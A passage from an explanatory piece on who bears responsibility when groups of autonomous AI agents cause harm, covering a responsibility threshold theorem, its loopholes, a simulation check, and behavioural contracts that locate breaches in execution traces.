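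The threshold also has odd consequences. Λ depends on the least autonomous AI agent, so if a closely supervised agent that only converts currencies joined the loop, the whole group could fall below the threshold. Larger loops have higher thresholds, 0.5 for two members and 0.9 for ten, because more members can each take a small share of responsibility. In practice, though, responsibility is often harder to assign when more people are involved.

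Tibebu and Shemtaga note that requiring the shares to add up only to some γ below 1 raises the threshold to 1 − γ/n but doesn't remove it. For γ = 0.8 and three members, the threshold is 0.733. They also accept that groups can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping one of its requirements, for example by holding a coalition responsible as a whole. The law already does something similar when it makes each of several defendants liable for an entire harm. Making the shop liable for its agents' mistakes, whether or not anybody foresaw them, would also avoid the conclusion.

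They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and the results matched the formula every time. They acknowledge that this confirms only that the model is internally consistent. Nobody has yet measured these autonomy scores in a working system.

Behavioural contracts may offer a more practical way to assign responsibility. If the investigator passes on a wrong amount when its contract requires the amount to match the order record, the trace shows that the investigator broke its contract and the payer didn't. The companies can agree beforehand who pays for such a breach, even in a feedback loop, because each breach can be located in the trace. If the group causes harm while every agent keeps its contract, as with the two refunds of 150 euros for one order, the companies need a separate agreement about who is responsible for gaps in the contracts.
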